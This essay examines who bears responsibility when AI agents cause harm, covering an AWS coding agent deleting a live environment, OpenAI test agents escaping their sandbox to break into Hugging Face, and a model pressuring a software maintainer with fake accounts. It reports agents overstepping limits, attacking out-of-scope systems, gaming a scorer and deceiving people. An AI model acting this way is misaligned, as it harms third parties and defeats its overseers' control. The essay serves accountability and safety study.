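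One person's blame for an accident need not reduce anyone else's. Vasquez can deserve all the blame for not watching the road while people at Uber deserve blame for decisions she could not affect. Elish likewise accepts that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island helped to cause the accident. An operator's negligence therefore doesn't rule out a moral crumple zone, which forms when other people treat the negligence as a reason not to examine anyone else's part in the accident.

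By that standard, the term fits the criminal case better than the overall response to the crash. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, but the NTSB examined Uber's decisions in detail, Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and criticised Vasquez, Herzberg, Uber and the federal regulator. Tempe's police had also called it "entirely avoidable" (Insurance Journal, 2019).

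### Thirteen hours at Amazon Web Services

In mid-December 2025, a service at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), went down for 13 hours after engineers let the coding agent Kiro make changes to it. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which relied on four people familiar with the matter, the agent had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

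Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the fault lay in a role, a set of permissions assigned to a user or program, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had enquired about it.

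The two sides also disagreed about a second outage. The Financial Times reported that employees had described one involving another AI tool. It also reported that Amazon had attributed both outages to user error and denied that the second affected a "customer facing AWS service". In a later statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened, but elsewhere in Amazon.

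The two sides largely agree about what happened in the December outage. Neither denies that the agent made the change or that the engineer's access was too broad. They mainly dispute what to call it. Choosing what an access role allows is a design decision, but whoever configured this role may have made a mistake, so "error" could be accurate. "User error" is more misleading because it suggests that someone did something wrong while using Kiro.

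Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Those permissions explain why the deletion succeeded, but not why nobody stopped it. Either an engineer approved the deletion or someone had turned off the authorisation requests, and Amazon did not say which. Approving a clearly described deletion would look like an individual's error, whereas turning off approvals for a whole team would be a design decision.

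Amazon's argument about other tools is correct but incomplete. A careless engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but the permission can be riskier when an agent has it, because an experienced engineer might never consider deleting a live environment to fix a problem in it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures that would allow a comparison.

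### Five tests

Five questions help to separate error from design. The first is what Neil Johnston, who worked on aviation safety, called the substitution test, which Reason later adopted.

| Question | Suggests an individual's error | Suggests a design decision |
|---|---|---|
| Would another competent person have done the same? | Most would have acted differently | Most would have done the same |
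| Would the fault recur with different staff? | It would probably disappear | It would remain |
| Was this kind of harm foreseeable? | Only to the person acting at the time | To those who set up the system |
| Who had the power to change what went wrong? | The operator | Managers, developers or suppliers |
| What did the repair change? | A person's training or job | Permissions, approval steps or defaults |

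Whether another competent person would have done the same depends on how an investigator describes the act. Many operators would not have played a television show while supervising a car, so on that description Vasquez made an individual error. But few people could have stayed fully alert while sitting alone in a car that nearly always drove itself. At AWS, an engineer who let Kiro use their own permissions was doing what employees described as usual. Skipping the second approval was less usual, and whether it was careless depends on whether the rules covered changes made by an agent. Amazon made peer review mandatory only afterwards.

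Uber's software would still have failed to anticipate Herzberg's path with a different operator in the car. Suppose that a fleet's software fails dangerously 50 times a year and that its operators watch the road 90% of the time. The company should then expect an operator to be looking away during about five of those failures. With two operators in each car whose attention lapses independently, the expected number falls to one every two years, though the real improvement could be smaller because two people may distract each other. The company can predict how often these lapses will happen across its fleet, even if each one looks like bad luck, and only the company can choose how many people to put in each car.

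The AWS role would also have remained misconfigured no matter who was on duty. If, as Amazon argues in its main defence, any tool or person could have caused the outage with that role, then the problem was the role, and disciplining one engineer would not have solved it.

The evidence that the harm was foreseeable is stronger for Uber than for AWS. Uber had trained its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such people. The company also knew that some operators used their phones. It could not have predicted this particular crash, but it had good reason to expect one like it. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", but did so anonymously and with the benefit of hindsight. AWS's usual requirement for a second approval is better evidence, because it suggests that the company already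 knew one person's change could damage a live system.

One test of responsibility is who had the power to change what happened. Only Vasquez could have put the phone away, and only Uber could have kept the Volvo's automatic emergency braking on. Arizona could have required a safety plan before allowing the tests. Each can fairly be asked about what they controlled. At AWS, the engineer might have been able to give Kiro narrower access or supervise it more closely, but could not have made peer review mandatory across the company. Amazon did not say who had configured the role, which is the most important fact for applying this test.

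Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and installed cameras that sounded an alert when the operator looked away. It also revised the driving software. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a revised version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber expanded its training too, but most of the changes were to the system. Amazon called its outage a user error, but then added staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Peer review is an approval step, so Amazon's response was also largely a change of design.

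This last test is the least reliable of the five. A company may repair whatever is cheapest, or make a visible change to reassure customers. Amazon said it added the safeguards because it tries to learn from every incident, however small. US courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of negligence, partly because that would discourage companies from making repairs.

### When both findings are true

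The tests can give different answers about the same event without contradicting each other. In Tempe, an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, and so would the Volvo's own braking system. Correcting either failure would probably have been enough, so it makes little sense to ask whether the crash was 60% Vasquez's doing and 40% Uber's. A court may still need percentages to divide compensation, but it would have to base them on something other than cause, such as how badly each party behaved.

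Amazon's retail website later had four serious outages in one week in March 2026, including one that lasted six hours, according to Fortune (2026). Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) describes an Amazon briefing note that listed, among the contributing factors, new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Amazon deleted a reference to AI's role before staff met to discuss the outages, according to a CNBC report cited by Fortune (2026).

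Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the outage to a user error that its systems had allowed "to have broader impact than it should have". It denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI, but said it had updated its internal guidance.

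This explanation is more useful than "user error, not AI error" because it separates the mistake from the conditions that made it damaging, but it doesn't fully explain those conditions. The engineer should have to explain why they trusted the advice, and others should have to explain why the wiki was out of date and why a single mistake could spread so far. Retraining the engineer would address only the first of these problems.

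## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, decision by decision

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and onto the internet, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and copied credentials and private code. Amazon never said who had configured the role behind its December outage, but OpenAI has published much more about its incident, including when staff noticed warning signs and what they did about them.

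OpenAI had built the agents, connected them to its systems and run the tests, so it could not shift accountability to a supplier or a customer. The remaining question is which of its people knew enough to stop the tests, and when they knew it. The dates in this section come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents were exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | No shutdown |
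| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were scanning the research network | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An intruder had administrator control of a shared service | Took it offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Nothing new | Restarted the hacking tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | No decision |
| 19 to 20 July | An alert, then evidence of the link to Hugging Face | Stopped the test and told Hugging Face |
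| 21 July | The investigation continued | Told the public |
| 23 to 29 July | Related models were still running | Shut them down in stages |

### The test conditions

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI ran the tasks in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, and left out the filters that block hacking in its public products. It had a good reason to leave them out, because testers learn little about the most a model can do if it refuses to try, but this meant that safety depended on the sandbox.

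Several other choices made the sandbox more likely to fail. The main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, also took part. Some agents could reason for far longer than customers' agents can. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared store of software packages, and many used the same credential for it. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of them (about 22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

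OpenAI also left out the standing instructions its commercial products give agents. In preliminary experiments after the incident, restoring both these instructions and the rest of the product's software could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task by more than 99%. In tests on some of the recorded runs, Codex's automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

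OpenAI presents these results as evidence that its products are safer than its test environment. The results also show that OpenAI had useful precautions available and did not use them. Some of these precautions might have spoiled the measurement, since an agent with strict instructions may also try less hard on its assigned target. A reviewer that allowed attacks on that target and blocked everything else would have interfered less. That limit was easy to state, and Yang and colleagues found that machine checkers do much better when someone states the limits.

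### The first sighting

The behaviour began in training. On 12 May an agent needed a file it couldn't reach and left a message in the package store asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found the message and added their own. By 26 May some agents had also got onto the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) says that the team took no action to shut the work down.

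Nobody treated this as an emergency, which is understandable. An agent's request for a missing file is odd but not obviously dangerous, and OpenAI apparently had no agreed list of agent behaviours that staff must report to the people who handle incidents, though it is now writing one. A closer look would have found that, on the same day, agents in another research project used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials to post material on the Hugging Face site. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July intrusion. The team could have raised the alarm, and OpenAI could have withdrawn the shared credential then instead of in July.

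Leaving the behaviour alone also affected the model, because OpenAI was training the prototype while the message board and the unauthorised internet access existed. Its later review found cases where agents earned rewards for getting round their limits, and over one training run they probed their surroundings more and more often. The July agents had therefore probably learned some of the behaviour that staff left alone in May.

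### The alert of 27 June

A month later, a security tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The staff on call knew a good deal, but not that agents had gained administrator access to the store the day before. Staff did not discover this until 5 July. In their entry for 27 June, Nguyen and colleagues write that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages. That count comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It covers 8 to 13 July, so the staff on call in June probably saw less activity.

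OpenAI gives no reason for their advice. Scanning may have looked normal in a test of hacking, although the agents were scanning OpenAI's own network rather than the software they had to attack. Staff may also have trusted the sandbox. OpenAI had 14 days between this alert and the intrusion, whereas PocketOS had nine seconds. Even a week's investigation would have left time to act, and pausing one evaluation would have caused only some delay.

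The advice could be called human error, since it was an individual judgement that turned out badly, but the staff were working under an arrangement that let a test continue unless someone decided to stop it. OpenAI has since reversed this for its most severe alerts, and now expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This changes the arrangement from something like a veto towards an approval step. If the new rule had been in force in June, the outcome would have depended much less on who was on call.

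### The restart

Late on 4 July the package store stopped working under the agents' traffic. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised account and other evidence of a full takeover. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July they had rebuilt the store, blocked the flaw the agents had used, reported it to JFrog, the store's maker, and removed the shared credential from new work. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

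This was a quick and competent repair of faulty software, but it did not deal with the agents that had gone looking for the fault. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about it or see why communication between agents mattered.

OpenAI stresses that the agents got out in July through a different, previously unknown flaw. Staff can't reasonably be blamed for failing to find that flaw in two days. But ExploitGym measures how well models find and exploit flaws, and agents taking the test had just done so on OpenAI's own equipment. The restart relied on the same product having no other flaw that the agents could reach.

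OpenAI could instead have resumed its other work and left ExploitGym off, or put a second, independent barrier between the sandboxes and the internet. On 20 July it blocked outgoing connections from the research environment and cut off access to the store, so it could restrict access at short notice, although this would delay any research that needed the connection. The restart is the hardest decision in the sequence to defend, and OpenAI does not say in its account of it who approved it.

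### Six days without a decision

From 8 to 13 July, nobody at OpenAI made a decision about the message board or the attack because nobody there knew about them. METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack. The Decoder, drawing on Hugging Face's forensic analysis, reports roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days. A person approving them one at a time would have had about twelve seconds for each. At that stage, OpenAI needed automatic limits or a monitor that could raise the alarm.

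OpenAI already had software for monitoring models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. But it had used this software mainly on agents that write code inside the company, and much less on research. OpenAI says the system it now runs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It revised that system after the incident, so the claim is weaker evidence about what the July version would have caught.

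Hugging Face had no say in the test. Some of the credentials the agents used were in a public dataset on its site, so it might have been able to find and cancel them, but that would not have fixed the flaws in its own systems. It detected and contained the intrusion, and it contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July.

### Disclosure and shutdown

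On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems led its security staff to credentials that agents had gathered. They contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July, and the two companies found that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its part the next day.

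Once staff had made the connection, they quickly told the victim and the public, but they took longer to stop the models. OpenAI ended the ExploitGym runs on 20 July, reported that it had shut down the prototype's wider family of models by 23 July, and stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down one more version that it had missed.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a 64-day sequence, from the first sighting to this last shutdown. The final nine days were much less dangerous than the first 55 because OpenAI had by then restricted the research environment's connections. Still, the company could not easily find and stop every copy of a model, just as Knight Capital could not easily stop its router. OpenAI is now developing a tool that can halt evaluations across the whole company.

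### Unintended, misaligned or rogue

OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tasks, and as "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". It attributes them to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It writes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2026) called the incident "unprecedented".

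The timeline supports only part of this description. The scale of the attack was new, and OpenAI had reason to be surprised by it. But impossible tasks, persistent agents and shared messages had already occurred together in May. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), an OpenAI employee told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The argument that the danger was clear only in hindsight fits the response in May better than the restart, which came after responders had seen the takeover of the package store.

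Outside investigators have studied the agents more closely than they have studied the company. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with AI tools that METR says were often unreliable. They found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was out of scope. The most common goal in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The attack was unnecessary even for cheating, because agents had worked out a universal cheat within four hours. They did not use it because they expected the scorer to check their methods, but METR understands that OpenAI had never built that check.

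METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from the redactions noted in it. The agreed scope matters more for accountability. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains in a summary with the same title that the work covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs were. The findings help explain why the agents attacked, but they are not evidence that OpenAI's managers acted reasonably.

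Nguyen and colleagues think this focus is a mistake. They see the incident as "conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards", and argue that investigators who start from the model's behaviour risk "building the company's defense for it". If investigators blame a rogue agent, they don't have to ask who restarted the test. Nguyen and colleagues want them to begin with people's decisions.

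Nguyen and colleagues criticise AI companies for using the word "rogue", but journalists and politicians use it too. The Associated Press published O'Brien's (2026) story, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, and a US Senate subcommittee titled a hearing "Rogue AI". The word can therefore draw attention away from a company even when the person using it is not trying to protect it.

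Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has also objected to such language. In remarks on 25 September, quoted in Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, he argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He added that audit trails show what really happened. The comparison is a little too simple for this case, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But a company that runs a dangerous machine is responsible for containing it, whether or not anyone told the machine to break out.

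### Behaviour and management as joint causes

The agents would probably not have attacked Hugging Face if they had given up on impossible tasks, or if OpenAI had left ExploitGym off on 7 July. As in Tempe, correcting either failure might have been enough, so an account of the causes should include both.

Management decisions also explain some of the behaviour. OpenAI trained the prototype for persistence and collaboration, rewarded some runs in which agents got round their limits, and gave agents tasks with no legitimate solution. These decisions did much to make the attack likely, although nobody at the company chose it. Describing the behaviour only as a property of the model leaves them out.

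Ignoring the behaviour would be a mistake too. On 19 July, less than three hours after the alert, agents obtained credentials connected with the security tool that had raised it. Shared credentials and unheeded alerts are conventional failures, but a manager who expected these agents to behave like conventional software would set controls that were too weak. Nguyen and colleagues write, however, that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. Stopping the test on 27 June required no new technology.

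The two explanations differ mainly on what to fix and whom to blame. If OpenAI only retrained the model, its next prototype might run with the same shared services and the same way of handling alerts. OpenAI's plan has four parts. Alignment concerns how models behave, while the other three (security, monitoring and incident response) mostly change the organisation around them. This plan suggests that the company treated much of the problem as one of design.

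How much blame someone deserves also depends on when they made their decision. In early May, few people would have expected separate agents to start leaving one another messages, so surprise was a good excuse. It was a weaker excuse by 27 June, and by 7 July anyone who knew about both the message board and the takeover could hardly claim to be surprised. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the person who approved the restart knew about both, which is the fact that matters most for judging that person.

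### When the tester is not the developer

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had an incident in its own testing the same month. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and adds that the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off.

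OpenAI trained the model, set the test conditions and answered the alerts itself. In the British case, Anthropic had trained the model and the institute ran the test, so it was easier for neither to be held responsible. Anthropic's phrase describes the model's conduct, which Anthropic's training helped to shape. But that conduct could affect a third party only because the test had live internet access, which the institute, as the deployer, should have to explain. The two organizations could have agreed beforehand who would decide on network access and who could stop the run.

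The institute also replayed the scenario, and telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. OpenAI got far better results, but it used different models and changed both the instructions and the surrounding software, so its results don't show that a written warning would have been enough at either place.

### The official inquiries

OpenAI's report provides an explanation, but accountability in Bovens's sense also needs a forum to judge it. Several official bodies have begun inquiries. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office announced an investigation on 24 August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Montana and a US Senate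 subcommittee have opened others.

California began its investigation in September and announced a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier, has also served a subpoena, the most recent step by any of these authorities. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported it on 2 November.

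The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI's July disclosure, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. Walker also reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, and that a public interest law group has sued the company over the breach.

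*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and the agency plans to make senior executives testify. METR is also a subject of the inquiry, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). That puts one of the few outside sources of evidence about the incident under investigation, though it does not mean that METR did anything wrong.

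So far these authorities have announced demands for evidence but no findings. According to Curi's source, the FTC is focusing on possible violations of consumer protection law. Such a case could be decided on what OpenAI told its customers about safety, without anyone having to explain why the tests resumed on 7 July.

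## How responsibility is divided, and whether some falls on no one

OpenAI has not named the person who approved the restart of 7 July, but that person was one of many who contributed to what the agents did. Others trained the prototype to be persistent, gave many sandboxes the same credential or advised in June that the test could continue. With so many people involved, each person's part may look too small to matter. And if nobody controlled or foresaw the agents' actions, some philosophers would say that nobody is responsible for them.

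### Many hands

In her 1996 paper "Accountability in a Computerized Society", the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability. The first is the problem of *many hands*. Many people and companies contribute to a computer system, and when it does harm, each can point to someone else's contribution. The other three are that people accept bugs as unavoidable, that they blame the computer, and that software companies keep ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

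*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies these barriers to machine learning. It uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action. The involvement of many hands obscures who caused the harm, and describing failures as bugs obscures whether anyone was at fault. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while a user on Railway's forum blamed PocketOS, and each had some grounds for doing so.

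Cooper and colleagues also note that someone can be accountable without having directly caused the harm. A company can therefore decide before anything goes wrong who must answer for an agent, even if it is later hard to say who deserves blame.

### A measure of shared responsibility

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident they could not have avoided by acting differently. This rule is sensible for one person but works poorly for a group. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result by voting differently, yet together the voters elected the candidate.

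The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), deal with this by making responsibility a matter of degree. A contributor's degree of responsibility is

*1 / (k + 1)*

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that contributor alone. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate had won 6–5, each of the six supporters would have a degree of 1. Anyone who did not contribute to the outcome has a degree of 0.

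Suppose three employees review an agent's request to delete a database, and all of them approve it. How responsible each of them is depends on how many approvals the company required.

| Approvals required | Other changes needed (k) | Each employee's degree | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Any two of the three | 1 | 1/2 | 1½ |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 3 |

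The employees did the same thing in every row. If one approval had been enough, an employee's decision would have mattered only if both colleagues had refused, but if the company had required all three, any one of them could have saved the database by refusing. Requiring every approval gives the best protection and also leaves each employee most responsible. A company that adds approvers but lets any one of them pass a request gets a weaker check, and each approver can say with some justification that their decision hardly mattered.

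The table leaves out whoever chose the rule. Suppose one approval was enough, but an investigator treats this rule as something that could have been different. Changing it to require all three approvals would make each employee's decision decisive. Because that takes only one change, each employee's degree of responsibility rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The manager who chose the rule also has a degree of 1/2, because the stricter rule would have saved the database if just one employee had refused. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that it may not be obvious which variables to include. An investigator who includes only what people did on the day will find no responsibility for design, because the method can assign responsibility only to choices in the model.

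The degrees of responsibility do not have to add up to 1. In Tempe, Vasquez's inattention and Uber's decision to disable the Volvo's automatic braking would each have a degree of 1, because correcting either would probably have prevented the death. In the lamp case, the employee's vague request and the missing limit on the number of refunds would also each have a degree of 1. If responsibility were a fixed quantity, a company could reduce everyone's share by involving more people.

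*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) later refined the underlying definition of a cause to allow for what is normal, since people tend to pick out the unusual event as the cause. This helps explain why a careless request attracts more attention than a missing limit. The request was made that day, whereas the limit had been missing for months and had come to seem normal.

### What each party knew

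A person can be fully responsible in this sense for a harm they had no reason to expect. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets, the others hold blanks, and none of the marksmen knows which rifle is live. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

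A person's degree of blame can be calculated from what they knew or from what they should have known. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame for the patient's death is 0 if the calculation uses what the doctor knew. It is much higher if the calculation uses what the doctor should have known, provided the danger was well documented and the doctor should have checked.

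The same calculation shows why a design decision can deserve more blame than an operator's mistake. Suppose one complaint in 100,000 contains a remark that would lead the marketplace's agent to refund every buyer of a product. Suppose also that either a clearer request or a limit on the number of refunds would prevent this. An employee who forwards one complaint with a vague request has a degree of blame of 1/100,000 for a mass refund. The manager's decision to set no limit affects every complaint. At 20,000 complaints a day, the manager should expect about six mass refunds in 30 days, with an over 99% chance of at least one. The manager's degree of blame for a mass refund that month is therefore close to 1, provided the manager knew the rate or should have found it out.

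Chockler and Halpern do not present their figures as moral judgments, because their definitions leave out people's intentions and alternatives. They write that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima, but that judging his decision also requires comparing it with what else he could have done. A missing limit on refunds is easier to judge, because a limit would have taken little effort to set and would have delayed only a few legitimate refunds.

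### Decisions that nobody could stop alone

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use a stricter test. They count someone as responsible only if that person could at some point have prevented the outcome whatever everyone else did. Their example is the launch of American nuclear missiles, which requires an order from the president and two officers turning their keys at the same moment. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, because any of them could have prevented it. If the president gives the order but an officer doesn't turn the key, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because no one person could have guaranteed a launch.

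By this test, the three employees who approved the deletion are all responsible if the company required all three approvals. If any one approval was enough and they decided at the same time, none of them is responsible, because none could have blocked the request alone. In that second case, Chockler and Halpern would give each employee a degree of responsibility of 1/3.

Naumov and Tao consider procedures in which everyone knows the earlier decisions. They prove that such a procedure always leaves someone responsible for the outcome only if, however events unfold, somebody at some point can settle the matter either way. In their example, a university dean may decide a question personally or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can settle the vote alone, but the dean could have decided the question and is therefore responsible for whatever the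 committee decides.

A deployer is usually in the dean's position. The marketplace gave refund decisions to an agent when it could have kept them for its own staff. This test makes the marketplace responsible even for results it could not have imagined. For cases in which people lack information, Naumov and Tao soften the test by also requiring that a person knew how to prevent the outcome. A manager who knew that a limit would prevent mass refunds meets that requirement, even if they did not foresee the message about the lamp.

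In a companion paper, *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) consider the opposite problem, in which several people are responsible for the same outcome and can each blame the others. They prove that when two parties decide in turn, the only way to prevent this is to let one of them control the result. A company that wants a second approver with real power must therefore accept that both approvers may be responsible for the same harm. Naumov and Tao regard shared responsibility as generally undesirable, but it seems acceptable for a decision like deleting a live database, since the alternative is to rely on one person.

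### The argument for a responsibility gap

All of this assumes that at least one person had enough control to be responsible. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this assumption fails for machines that learn. People who use an ordinary machine according to its manual accept responsibility for what it does, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from its specification. Both rules depend on control, because a person is responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives.

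One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation, and the building's operators did nothing wrong. Human supervision often doesn't solve the problem, because the machine may have more information than the supervisor or act too quickly for them to intervene. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be held responsible, and that society will keep using such machines because it needs them.

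Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). If a weapon that chooses its own targets kills civilians, the programmers can say they warned of the risk, and the commanding officer can say nobody could control the choice of target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, and concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

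These arguments are convincing about individual actions. Nobody at the marketplace could have predicted that the agent would treat a buyer's remark as a reason to refund 300 people. But someone can control the range of a machine's possible actions without being able to predict which one it will take. The lift manufacturer in Matthias's example could have added a rule that no passenger waits more than five minutes, whatever the software had learned. A deployer has this kind of control when it chooses an agent's permissions. Matthias nearly accepts this point in a footnote, which allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. Sparrow's conclusion also supports it. If nobody can answer for what a system may do, that is a reason to restrict the system, and a deployer that ignores this reason can be asked to defend that decision.

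Matthias was also writing about machines that keep learning while they work. Most commercial agents run on a model whose main training is over, though they are still hard to predict because they respond to whatever they encounter. OpenAI's prototype was closer to Matthias's description in May, when it was still in training and was sometimes rewarded for getting around its limits. But OpenAI controlled that training, so the prototype is a poor example of a machine that its maker could no longer influence.

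Some harms will still fit the argument. Suppose the marketplace had tested its agent, limited it to three refunds an hour and had an employee check the totals, and a seller still lost £90 to three mistaken refunds. Perhaps nobody did anything wrong, though the marketplace could still compensate the seller. Matthias mentions a similar case, in which a remotely driven Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm and people accept the loss as an accident.

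### Four kinds of gap

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that "the responsibility gap" is four gaps with different causes. Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with one of them, the gap in culpability.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Every decision about the refund agent was reasonable, and a seller still lost money |
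| Moral accountability | Someone who understands the action well enough to explain it to the people affected | The employee can't tell the seller why the agent refunded 300 buyers |
| Public accountability | An explanation that citizens can obtain from a public body | A benefits office can't say why its agent stopped a payment |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing the harm is their job, and are able and willing to do it | Nobody at the marketplace thought that limiting the number of refunds was their job |

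Knowing who chose the permissions does much to fill the first gap. It does less for the second, because identifying the manager who set no limit doesn't explain why the agent interpreted the message as it did. The fourth gap opens before any harm occurs, and an organisation can close it by making someone responsible. The FCA found that some trading firms had not clearly recorded who owned their controls, which is an example of this gap arising without machine learning.

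### Replies to the argument

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich replied to Sparrow in 2019 that commanders control whether an autonomous weapon causes harm, because they decide whether to deploy it. Being in command can make them responsible even if they don't choose the target. This argument applies well to a company that knowingly gave an agent the power to do the damage, but less well to PocketOS, which stored a token without knowing that the token could delete volumes. PocketOS commanded the agent, while Railway had decided what the token could do. Himmelreich's argument does not settle how to divide responsibility between two organisations that each controlled part of the system.

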